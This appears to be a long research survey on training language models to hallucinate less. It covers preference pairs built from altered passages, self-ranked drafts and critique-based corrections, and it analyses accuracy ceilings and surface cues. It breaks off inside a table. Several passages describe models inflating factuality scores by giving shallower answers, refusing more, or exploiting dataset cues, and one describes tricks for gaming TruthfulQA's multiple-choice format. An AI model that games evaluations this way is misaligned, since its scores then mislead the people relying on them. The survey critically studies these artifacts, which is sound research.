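Many systems search for documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search sometimes returns a misleading document. Lee, Lin and Tan (2025), in *Finetune-RAG*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore such documents. They used 1,653 examples from legal documents, scientific papers, news and other sources. Each example has a passage from a real document, a fictitious passage written by GPT-4o, a question, and an answer that GPT-4o wrote from the real passage alone. The model receives the question and both passages and learns to produce that answer.

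Accuracy on the test questions rose from 76.97% (127 of 165) to 98.18% (162 of 165). GPT-4o judged the answers using only the real passage, and marked an answer as accurate if it added no details to that passage. This tests consistency with the source, and it is lenient towards short answers because an answer that covers only part of the question still passes.

In a second run, Lee and colleagues used tags to mark where each passage began and ended. After four of the 20 training steps, accuracy had risen from 78.79% to 87.88%, but GPT-4o's rating for depth had dropped from 8.19 to 5.47 out of 10. The model was apparently passing more often by saying less. By the end, accuracy was 96.97% and depth had recovered to 8.64, slightly above where it started. The final gain in accuracy therefore doesn't seem to come from shallower answers, at least by GPT-4o's ratings.

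It is less clear how the model chooses between the passages. Sometimes only one passage answers the question, for example if the other is about a different company with a similar name. But if both answer the question and contradict each other, the model needs another way to choose, and its instructions tell it not to use its own knowledge. One remaining difference is that GPT-4o wrote every fictitious passage, while the others came from real documents. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's text may have features that real search errors lack. They did not test the model on such errors, or on true passages that GPT-4o had rewritten.

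### Ranking the model's own drafts

A pair can also consist of two passages the model wrote itself, with no inserted errors. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Llama models with 7 billion parameters write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split each draft into separate claims, and a smaller model checked every claim against Wikipedia. For any two drafts on the same prompt, the researchers labeled the one with the larger share of supported claims as chosen and the other as rejected. They then used DPO to train the models on these pairs.

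A second version of the method does not need Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answers it 20 times. The share of answers that match the most common one measures confidence. The draft with the higher average confidence becomes the chosen text.

These experiments measured factual accuracy against Wikipedia. The preprint of November 2023 reports 58% fewer errors per claim in biographies and 40% fewer in medical answers, compared with the chat version of Llama 2. (The abstract of the conference version gives different figures.) That comparison overstates the method's effect, because the trained model started from the base version of Llama 2 and the two models differ in more than this training. When Tian and colleagues started from the chat version itself, the error rate fell from 25.2% to 16.9% in biographies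 (a 33% reduction) and from 36.4% to 31.8% in medical answers (a 13% reduction).

Tian and colleagues used the same Wikipedia checker to rank the training drafts and score the final texts, so the model could have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. They therefore hired people to check texts from Llama 1. These checks showed that the share of correct facts rose from 58.2% to 84.6% in biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% in medical answers. This is good evidence that the model wrote fewer falsehoods on these tasks.

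The trained models also wrote in a different style, with simpler sentences and fewer casual phrases, and some of their biographies presented facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated 31 of 40 texts by the trained Llama 1 as less conversational than the earlier model's. Ranking drafts by their facts evidently rewarded a dry style as well. That may be harmless in a biography, but it shows that training on self-made errors teaches more than accuracy.

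Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, extended this approach by correcting the drafts. A checker called FENCE compares each claim with search results, Wikipedia and a database of facts, and writes a short explanation of any error. The model then revises its draft. This resembles altering a passage in reverse, since it starts with the model's own false text and produces a truer copy.

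They warn that a correction can introduce a little-known fact that the writer never learned properly, and that training on such facts could increase hallucination. Before correcting a claim, the procedure therefore prompts the writer to judge whether it is true without access to any documents. If the answer is "unknown", the procedure deletes the claim instead. In one example, a biography calls the American football executive Ted Thompson a coach and gives his birthday as 17 April 1953. The procedure corrects his job but deletes the birthday, although it had found the right date, 17 January.

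FENCE then scores all the drafts and revisions, and the writer trains on the best of them before DPO on pairs. Xie and colleagues used 400 prompts for training and 100 for testing. They also tried several ways of making the pairs, with FENCE as the checker each time:

| How the pairs for Llama 3 8B were made | Correct facts in new biographies |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.96% |
| Two of the model's own drafts, ranked by FENCE | 60.89% |
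| A draft and a corrected version | 58.91% |
| Drafts and corrected versions, all ranked together | 64.37% |
| The same, but with little-known facts deleted | 65.41% |

Correcting the drafts helped when combined with ranking, but correction alone did slightly worse than ranking alone. Deleting little-known facts added only about one point. That gain was similar when Xie and colleagues changed how many preferred texts they kept for each prompt, so it probably isn't due to chance, but it is much smaller than one might expect from the warning. The texts chosen for training kept getting more accurate with further rounds of correction, but the trained model stopped improving after the third round.

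### Fewer errors, or fewer facts?

Tian and Xie and their colleagues counted the facts in each biography, which makes it possible to see what the models gave up:

| Study | Model | Correct facts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, no further training | 19.03 | 6.41 |
| | Llama 2 base, fine-tuned on unranked drafts | 12.19 | 5.19 |
| | The same, then DPO on drafts ranked by Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 |
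| | The same, but DPO on drafts ranked by confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 |
| | Llama 2 chat, DPO on drafts ranked by Wikipedia | 19.94 | 4.06 |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, no further training | 10.70 | 17.04 |
| | Llama 2 chat, full method | 10.84 | 8.72 |
| | Llama 3 8B, no further training | 17.83 | 17.16 |
| | Llama 3 8B, full method | 20.40 | 10.79 |

(The two studies used different people and different ways of checking facts, so the scores for Llama 2 chat are not comparable between them.)

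Most of the trained models stated as many correct facts as before, or more. Llama 3 made 37% fewer errors and stated 14% more correct facts after Xie and colleagues trained it. Ranking by confidence was less successful, producing a model that made about a third as many errors as Llama 2 chat but stated 41% fewer correct facts. Some readers would accept that trade, but it is different from improving the model's factual knowledge.

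Xie and colleagues also found a shift that averages hide: their trained Llama 3 wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones. It refused more often when asked about obscure people, with replies such as "I'm not familiar with this person". The share of correct facts rose for people at every level of fame, so refusals don't explain the whole improvement. Declining to answer is often the right choice for a model without access to documents. But a user who asks about an obscure scientist may get nothing, where the original model would have given a few true facts mixed with false ones.

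### Inserted errors in general preference data

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, from January 2026, tests training on inserted errors with more recent models and a wider range of questions. Many of its 45,000 training pairs come from an existing preference dataset, and others contain inserted errors. The trained model wrote few, if any, of these errors.

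GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as factual or hallucinated, without a source document. Its instructions were strict: an answer counted as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or impossible to verify. The training therefore rewarded more than correct facts. GPT-4o-mini also judged the trained models, under more lenient instructions, and gave each answer a score from 0 to 10 for factuality. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored below 5, first on held-out questions from the same collection and then on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 requests:

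| Model | Held-out: original | Held-out: ordinary DPO | Held-out: new method | AlpacaEval: original | AlpacaEval: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
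| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On the held-out questions, six of the seven models improved, and Qwen3 8B made a fifth as many errors as before. On AlpacaEval, the changes were small and mixed, and Qwen3 8B got slightly worse. Most of the models had little room to improve there because the judge found few errors to begin with. Still, these results don't support the paper's conclusion that the benefit carries over consistently to new kinds of request.

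The held-out scores may also measure something other than factual accuracy. In one published example, a user asks for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini scored an answer that complied 1 out of 10 for factuality, because it encouraged illegal acts, and scored an answer that mostly refused 9 out of 10. If the held-out questions include many such requests, a model could score much better by learning to refuse them. The judge also rated 49.2% of Qwen3 8B's answers as inadequate for helpfulness before training, compared with 12.4% after, so at least part of the model's large gain in "factuality" could reflect better answers overall.

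People checked a sample of the judge's factuality scores and largely agreed with them (a correlation of 0.8). That supports using the scores for ordinary questions, but the encryption example shows that they can be badly wrong on others.

Helpfulness on the held-out questions rose for all seven models. On AlpacaEval, helpfulness hardly changed, except for a drop from 8.21 to 8.00 for Qwen3 8B and a rise from 7.30 to 7.60 for Llama 3.2 1B. The paper describes the trained Qwen2.5 14B's answers on TruthfulQA as more cautious and concise, but gives no lengths. That model chose the best of several given answers to 58.5% of the TruthfulQA questions, up from 50.0%. This result on questions from another source is encouraging, but choosing an answer is easier than writing one without false details.

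The experiments also don't show how much the inserted errors contributed. The researchers removed other parts of the method one at a time, such as the stronger push on factual pairs, but never trained a model without the inserted errors.

### When the task changes

Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, found that training a model on an artificial task could make it hallucinate more. They used no altered passages, but they too hoped that errors that are easy to produce and label could teach a model to avoid harder ones. Their task gives a model a list of names and asks for the first few that start with a certain letter. A program can immediately check whether the model has invented a name.

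Jones and colleagues trained Orca and Vicuna, two models with 13 billion parameters each, in two ways. The first method adjusted all the model's parameters. The second adjusted only a set of numbers added after the written text of the system message, the standing instructions that come before every request. They also ran each version with and without 50,000 ordinary reference prompts, on which the model had to keep giving its original answers.

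They then tested the models on answering questions from search results, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 judged source consistency, and any unsupported statement counted as a hallucination. These are the average percentages of texts with a hallucination:

| Model | Original | All weights, names only | All weights, names and reference prompts | System message, names only | System message, names and reference prompts |
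|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 25.8% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 23.6% | 18.3% |
| Vicuna | 35.9% | 58.2% | 33.7% | 48.3% | 33.4% |

Adjusting all the weights worked better on the names task but increased hallucination in three of the four cases on the realistic tasks. Orca improved only when training was limited to the system message. For Vicuna, the reference prompts mattered more, as both methods helped slightly when they were included and made hallucination worse when they weren't. Tuning Vicuna's system message on names alone raised its hallucination rate on clinical reports from 50.2% to 83.1%.

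Jones and colleagues included the reference prompts to stop the models from learning surface cues. For instance, if a model started new lines only when it invented names, training could teach it never to start a new line, which would spoil a clinical report. The Vicuna results fit that explanation. But the reference prompts might also have helped by keeping the model closer to its original state, regardless of whether it would otherwise have learned surface cues.

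Orca had the best result, but most of its improvement came from clinical reports, where the rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%. On the other two tasks, it fell by about two points.

Training on a model's own errors doesn't guarantee transfer either. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, made roughly 2,700 pairs for each of two Llama chat models by the method of Tian and colleagues, using biographies of famous people. They trained the models with DPO and four related methods, then measured factual accuracy on four kinds of request:

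- biographies of other people, as in training;
- open-ended requests, such as one to explain what a certain company does;
- questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his was the prize for 1921);
- short factual questions, such as which languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

For Llama 3 8B, almost every method improved the biographies. Scores on open-ended requests rose only slightly, and scores on the two sets of short questions fell by up to 8.47%.

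Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations. The training might have had too little effect outside biographies, or the models might have learned surface cues from the biographies and applied them where those cues did harm. To decide between these, they counted a token written by a trained model as shifted if the original model would have ranked it lower at that point. Shifted tokens were about a third as common in answers to open-ended requests as in biographies. They concluded that the training had too little effect outside biographies, and that surface cues were not the main problem.

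The test doesn't really establish this, because it covered Llama 2's biographies and answers to open-ended requests, not the short questions where scores had fallen. A weak training effect can explain why a model fails to improve, but a model that has barely changed should not get noticeably worse. A few changed tokens can also do a lot of damage in an answer of three or four words, since changing the first word may change the whole answer.

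To fix this, they added 2,063 pairs about single facts. In each pair, the model has to say whether a statement is true, and the chosen text is the correct verdict. They picked statements that the model judged correctly on some attempts but not others. The extra pairs raised scores by an average of 3.45% across familiar and unfamiliar requests. This would be expected if the original training had been too weak. But practice on a second kind of question could also help a model that had learned a cue from biographies, because the cue would no longer work on all of its training data.

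## What can a model check a paragraph against?

A sentence might give a little-known botanist's birth year as 1871, and an altered copy might give 1874. If the input includes her obituary, a model can find the year there and compare. It needs no earlier knowledge of the botanist, so the same skill works for people it has never encountered. The model learns to check whether a claim is consistent with a source. If the supplied documents contradict each other, as the real and fictitious passages in Finetune-RAG sometimes do, comparison alone doesn't show which is correct.

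Without the obituary, the checker can still compare the sentence with what the model learned in earlier training. "Knowing" the year here means only that the model tends to answer 1871 when asked.

Suppose a program changes a botanist's birth year from 1871 to 1874, and the model has no source document and never learned the year. It then can't tell from the content of the two sentences which one is true. If the botanist had really been born in 1874 and the program had changed the year to 1871, the training set would contain the same two sentences with the labels swapped, and nothing the model has learned would conflict with those labels. So no rule based on content can beat chance on such pairs. The training loss can still fall, but only if the model memorises the answers or uses surface cues.

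A model can use general knowledge to detect an impossible date in a paragraph about a botanist, even if it has learned nothing about that botanist, so Muhlgay and colleagues prefer internally consistent alterations.

### The best possible score without a source

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of correct and altered passages, and a checker judges them one at a time without a source. It knows a share $k$ of the tested facts and labels those passages correctly. On the others it guesses, and is right half the time. Its expected accuracy is

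$$A = k\cdot 1 + (1-k)\cdot\tfrac12 = \frac{1+k}{2}.$$

With $k = 0.6$, the ceiling is 80%, and it is the same for longer passages. If a passage states eight facts and one of them may be wrong, the best policy is to call the passage false only when it contradicts a fact the model has learned. This policy accepts every correct passage and catches a share $k$ of the altered ones, and the average of 1 and $k$ is again $(1+k)/2$.

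The formula also works backwards. A checker that scores 95% without a source must know 90% of the tested facts, or it must be using something other than knowledge. Researchers can estimate $k$ by simply asking the model about each fact, which makes this a cheap warning sign. (A text-only baseline is a more direct test for surface cues.)

The difficulty is deciding what counts as knowing. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each of their questions to PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, 170 times. They used ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They sorted the facts into four groups:

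- 24% were "highly known": the most probable answer was always right.
- 23% were "maybe known": it was right for some prompts but not others.
- 17% were "weakly known": only random samples were ever right.
- 36% were "unknown": no answer was right.

If all but the unknown facts count as known, $k$ is 0.64 and the ceiling is 82%. If only highly known facts count, the ceiling is 62%. A real checker's ceiling probably lies between the two, since its guesses about partly known facts should be somewhat better than chance.

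Giving the model a source raises the ceiling, because $k$ is then the share of facts that the model can check against either the source or its memory. If it can check 70% of the facts against retrieved documents and 60% of the rest against memory, $k$ is 0.88 and the ceiling is 94%. This may be why FAVA's corrections improved when it received more documents.

Because of this ceiling, training can strongly reward cues. If the model knows 60% of the facts ($k = 0.6$), a perfect rule based on content scores 80%, so a cue that gives the right label 90% of the time beats it. Using the cue only for facts the model doesn't know scores $0.6 + 0.4\times0.9 = 96\%$. The classification loss also rewards cues. For a fact it doesn't know, a model that judges only by content can do no better than output a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. Its average loss on single-fact passages therefore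 can't fall below $0.4\times0.69 = 0.28$, and any further drop must come from cues or memorised answers.

### True facts the model didn't know

Several experiments suggest that memorising the correct half of a pair can make a model less accurate about other things, even though the memorised text is true. None of them involved training on altered pairs, so the evidence is only indirect.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, such as where a place is or who someone is married to. The sets differed in how well the model already knew the answers. The test questions concerned other people and places, so the model could answer them only from its earlier training. The table gives accuracy at the best point in training and after 50 passes through the data, when the model had learned every training answer:

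| Training facts | All test questions, best point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known test facts, best point | Highly known test facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After learning thousands of unfamiliar true facts, the model failed on almost half the questions it had previously answered most reliably. Accuracy fell late in training because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Among the facts it learned from mixed training sets, unknown ones lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points for each tenth of the set they made up, while known ones raised it by about 0.7. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, by at most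 6 points, compared with at most 14 on the kinds that were included.

The facts the model had only partly learned made the best training data. That fits the later success of Yuan and colleagues, who added statements that their models classified correctly on only some attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. They took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". At the best point in training, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them, so it correctly answered about 36% of all questions, down from 43%. But the replacement prevented accuracy from declining later in training.

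Gekhman and colleagues deliberately kept false facts about real subjects out of their training data. Teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London, to use their example, would overwrite something it knows rather than add something new. The rejected half of an altered pair does contain such false facts, although preference training pushes the model away from them.

### Better text, worse model

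Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, ran a small study that comes closer, because it used preference pairs. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, with and without documents from a search. The documents made the biographies more accurate, so preferring those to the unaided ones looked like an easy way to teach accuracy. The researchers then tested the trained models, without documents, on 183 other people:

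| Model | Share of facts correct | Correct facts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own better drafts over its own worse ones | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

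In the last row, the chosen texts were generally more accurate than the rejected ones, yet the trained model made about 60% more errors than the untrained one. Lin, Gao and colleagues think the documents introduced facts that were new to the model, and that training on these facts made it more likely to write unfamiliar details.

Surface cues could also explain the result. The chosen and rejected biographies were produced by different processes, so they probably differed in style and in the kinds of detail they gave. A model could learn to write as if it had looked facts up, even when it had no documents to consult. When both drafts came from the model alone, both that difference and the harm disappeared. It would help separate the two explanations to alter a few facts in the biographies written with documents and use the altered copies as the rejected texts.

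The full FLAME method applies this lesson to general instructions. For questions that need facts, it trains the model on its own answers instead of human ones and adds preference pairs ranked by a fact-checker. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reproduced FLAME with Llama 2 70B and found a 2.6-point advantage over standard training on biographies, compared with the published 5.6. Standard DPO lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 51.6%, while FLAME's version lowered it only from 54.6% to 54.2%, so FLAME mostly avoided a loss in accuracy. The reproduction had to substitute other models for the original judges and rests on one training run, so the reason for the smaller gain is unclear.

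### Is it better to train on what a model believes?

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates whether training text is true from whether the model treats it as true, two properties that usually go together. The experiments used three 7-billion-parameter chat models. For each of the 7,207 people in a training set, the researchers took either the opening of the person's Wikipedia article or ten biographies written by the model, and split the text into single claims.

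They then filtered the claims in one of two ways. A checker could keep the claims that the Wikipedia article supported. Alternatively, a probe could predict from the model's activations whether each claim was true. Another language model joined the surviving claims into a new biography. The researchers also equalised the number of claims, because shorter biographies tend to contain proportionally fewer errors. These are the shares of supported claims in biographies of new people:

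| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia, claims the probe accepted | 66.9% | 42.6% | – |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Model's own text, claims Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own text, claims the probe accepted | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

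(For Llama 2, the probe rejected every claim from Wikipedia.)

The probe let through more false claims than the Wikipedia filter did, but training on its selection gave better results. This result is more convincing because the researchers scored the final biographies with the same checker they had used for the Wikipedia filtering, which should have favoured the Wikipedia filter. The probe also did better on definitions of medical terms. Its advantage was small for plot summaries, and for Llama 2 it was only 0.1 points.

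"Belief" may be too strong a word for what the probe measures, because the researchers trained it on labels that came from comparing claims with documents, so its output doesn't depend only on what the model believes. Where the probe and the Wikipedia filter gave different results, the claims that passed the probe were usually shorter and less detailed. A claim that someone was a scientist is less likely to be wrong than one that names her laboratory and the year she joined it. Equalising the number of claims doesn't correct for this, so part of the advantage could come from teaching the model to be vague.

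The models also wrote far less after training. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, which means supported claims fell from roughly 19 to 8. Mistral also declined to write 29% of the biographies. Training on random claims accounted for about half of its improvement, so a good deal of the benefit did not come from choosing true or believed claims.

These results suggest choosing pairs whose facts the model has already learned, but the benefit may be modest. When Xie and colleagues deleted little-known facts from their corrected drafts, accuracy rose by only about one point.

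### How new facts damage old ones

Training can also change how much a model knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment with newer open models and looked for the cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts that it had known before training:

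| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, adjusting only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Accuracy on the old facts peaked at about 93% and then fell by 15 points as the model learned the new ones. This lowered $k$ for the old facts from 0.93 to 0.78, so the ceiling on the score for altered versions of them would fall from about 96% to 89%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

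Self-distillation prevented most of the loss. After one pass over the known facts, the researchers froze a copy of the model, then penalized the model during the rest of training whenever its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. DPO's reference model serves a similar purpose, but FLAME's poor result shows that it isn't always enough.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while learning a million facts about places with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real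 ones.

They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject to a vector for each answer. Let $k_j$ be the vector for a new subject, $k_h$ the vector for an old one, $u_a$ the output vector for the new answer, and $\bar u$ the average output vector under the model's current predictions. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the old subject's score for any answer $y$ by

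$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\;k_h\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier has a less similar vector, so learning about it disturbs Milan less.

This is evidence against the earlier suggestion that models just learn to guess, since they got the same practice at answering with both kinds of place. It doesn't quite rule that out, because a model could learn to guess only when a subject looks like an ordinary place name.

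Kaplan and colleagues didn't test preference training, but the same algebra gives a prediction for an altered pair. In the Jobs sentences, the text before the year is identical, so $\bar u$ cancels and the step points along $u_{1985}-u_{1988}$. This step would make 1985 more likely relative to 1988 for Jobs and for anyone the model represents similarly, including an executive who did leave in 1988. Using pairs with varied dates might largely cancel these side effects on average, but the model could still get worse at individual facts.

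### Does the same fact survive a change of wording?

The discussion so far has treated a fact as known or unknown regardless of how a passage words it, but models may not work that way. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models, which score answers so that another model can train on the scores. It used 69 tests in which the training examples differed from the evaluation examples. Reward models based on LLaMA did well even when the difference was extreme, but their accuracy did not show which property they were scoring. Carefully chosen examples revealed that they often gave higher scores to answers resembling ordinary internet text than to answers that were true or followed the instructions.

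In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in ten newer models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and also asked the models whether each statement was true. With Llama 3.1 8B, every method reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. True and false statements became harder to separate when the researchers added typos or stray punctuation, reordered the words to sound like Yoda, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. The effect generally grew as the model assigned the text a lower probability.

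New probes were trained on the changed statements, so the decline can't just be an old probe failing on new text. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly in an ordinary test. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. With one kind of probe, the decline was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, although larger models did slightly better when asked directly.

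Typos and odd word order may make a sentence harder for a model to process, which is different from the model losing the fact behind it. Machine translation can also change a statement's meaning. Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases, because unusual ones are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. However, adding "not" barely affected one kind of probe, so that probe wasn't merely detecting familiar true sentences.

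A model that can recognise a fact in plain encyclopedic prose may fail to recognise it in a speech or a text message, styles that appear in FAVA's training data. The model then can't use the fact to check that passage, so training again rewards it for using any other difference between the original and altered versions. Researchers who estimate $k$ should therefore test each fact in the style of the passages themselves, because short, simple questions could make the ceiling look too high.

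## Which surface cues give altered text away, and do models use them?

The cues in a dataset depend on who or what made the alterations. Six kinds turn up in the pipelines described so far:

| Cue | Example | Why it predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| An unlikely name | "Charlton coach Bordeaux" in FactCC's data | A random swap ignores whether the name belongs to a person or a place |
| A clash with the rest of the paragraph | A couple marries in 2010 and divorces in 2009 | The edit changes one statement and leaves the others that depend on it |
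| Added length | "a former boxer" after Klitschko's name | The alteration adds words and never removes any |
| The inserting model's phrasing | An arcade game that revolutionised the industry | Only the altered passage contains sentences the model added |
| Negation words | "Snow wasn't predicted" | Adding "not" is the easiest way to make a sentence false |
| Edits in the same place | Galeshchuk's added details always follow the first name in the summary | A checker can ignore the rest of the text |

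If the alteration is always in the same position, a model can learn to look for other cues only there, and it isn't trained to find errors anywhere else. The position alone doesn't reveal whether a paragraph was altered, because the correct version has words there too.

### Contradictions inside a paragraph

It is debatable whether a contradiction within a paragraph is a surface cue. A paragraph that dates a couple's divorce before their wedding can't be entirely true, so even a reader who knows nothing about the couple has good reason to distrust it, whereas a word like "quit" gives no such reason.

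However, a contradiction shows only that one of the two dates is wrong, not which one, so an editor without a source would have to guess. Natural errors may also contradict the surrounding text less often than clumsy edits do. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so after a wrong wedding date it will probably generate a divorce date that fits. A checker trained on clumsy edits could become good at spotting contradictions but remain poor at spotting consistent falsehoods. That would be fine for a proofreading tool, but if the aim is to train a model to check facts, contradictions in the training data do the same harm as surface cues, because they let the model get the label right without checking any facts.

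Unlikely names are a mixed case too. Recognizing that a city can't coach a football club takes some knowledge of the world. But a checker that learns to flag anything improbable will also flag surprising truths, such as a correct statement about a coach whose surname is Paris.

### What a cue is worth in training

Suppose a mark appears in 80% of altered passages and 10% of correct ones, and the dataset contains equal numbers of each. A checker that calls a passage altered whenever it sees the mark has an accuracy of

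$$\tfrac12\cdot 0.80+\tfrac12\cdot 0.90 = 0.85,$$

without knowing a single fact. By the $(1+k)/2$ ceiling, a checker with no source document would need to know 70% of the tested facts to do as well.

Knowledge compares better with the mark on loss, which is what training reduces, than on error rate. A checker that uses only the mark does best by giving "altered" a probability of 0.89 when the mark is present and 0.18 when it is absent. Its average loss is then 0.42, compared with 0.69 for guessing. On passages that each test one fact, a checker that is certain about a share $k$ of the facts and guesses the rest has an average loss of $0.69(1-k)$. The two losses are equal when $k$ is about 0.4, so the mark alone gives a lower loss only when the model knows less than that share of the facts.

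A model can also use the mark only for facts it doesn't know, which gives an accuracy of 94% when $k = 0.6$. The mark is probably quicker to learn than the facts, since one rule applies to thousands of passages and each fact applies to only a few.

If the mark is as rare in natural errors as in correct text, the checker that relies on the mark alone catches 10% of those errors, and its accuracy falls to 50%. The accuracy of the checker that uses both the mark and factual knowledge falls from 94% to 80%. Its score on altered passages overstated its knowledge, which hasn't changed.

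### Guessing labels from the wording

To check whether a dataset contains surface cues, researchers use a text-only baseline, a simple predictor that is given only the wording, with no source and no knowledge of the subject. If it beats chance, the wording contains cues about which text was altered. This doesn't show that a larger model trained on the same data uses those cues.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) give an early example in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. They studied the FEVER dataset, which pairs each human-written claim with evidence that supports it, refutes it or doesn't settle the matter. The language model BERT got 61.7% of the labels right from the claims alone, compared with 33.3% for always choosing one label. A leading system that also read the evidence did only about 8 points better.

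Certain phrases explained much of this. The table shows how often a claim with each phrase had the label "refuted" in the training data:

| Phrase in the claim | Share refuted |
|---|---|
| did not | 83% |
| refused to | 87% |
| failed to | 88% |
| unable to | 88% |
| yet to | 90% |

Schuster and colleagues attribute this to the annotators, who often negated a true claim when they had to make it false. BERT might also have recognised some false claims because its earlier training included Wikipedia. To check this, they trained a simpler model on the claims, once with word representations learned from other text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so the knowledge in the learned representations made only a small difference.

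*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeated the test on a version of FEVER without the unsettled claims. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 79.1% from the claims alone and 92.2% with the evidence. The paper also found that wording predicted the label in two other collections of claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, so real falsehoods can have a recognisable style too. It might be reasonable for a checker to use that style if it stays the same after training, but there is no reason to expect that FEVER's annotators will write the claims it checks later.

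The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had another kind of weakness, which was that a model could often find the right answer from the options alone. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), a post about work by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, describes two tricks for doing this. The first is to eliminate any option that would make another option true as well, since only one can be correct. For example, if "Jesus turned water into wine" were correct, "water can be turned into wine" would be correct too, so the first option can be eliminated. The second trick is to pick the odd one out, since the wrong options often paraphrase each other. Together the tricks could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy. The language model Gemini scored about 67% when it applied them, compared with the 22% expected from guessing.

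These tricks need several options to compare, so a checker that judges one passage at a time can't use them. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question, matched in format and length where possible. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined this version and 13 other datasets using six features of each answer: the number of negation words, whether it opens with one, the share of hedging words such as "probably", the number of words, their average length, and how varied the words are.

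Their results below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random false item above a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. The mark in the worked example above would score 0.85.

| Dataset | AUROC from six features | What gives the label away |
|---|---|---|
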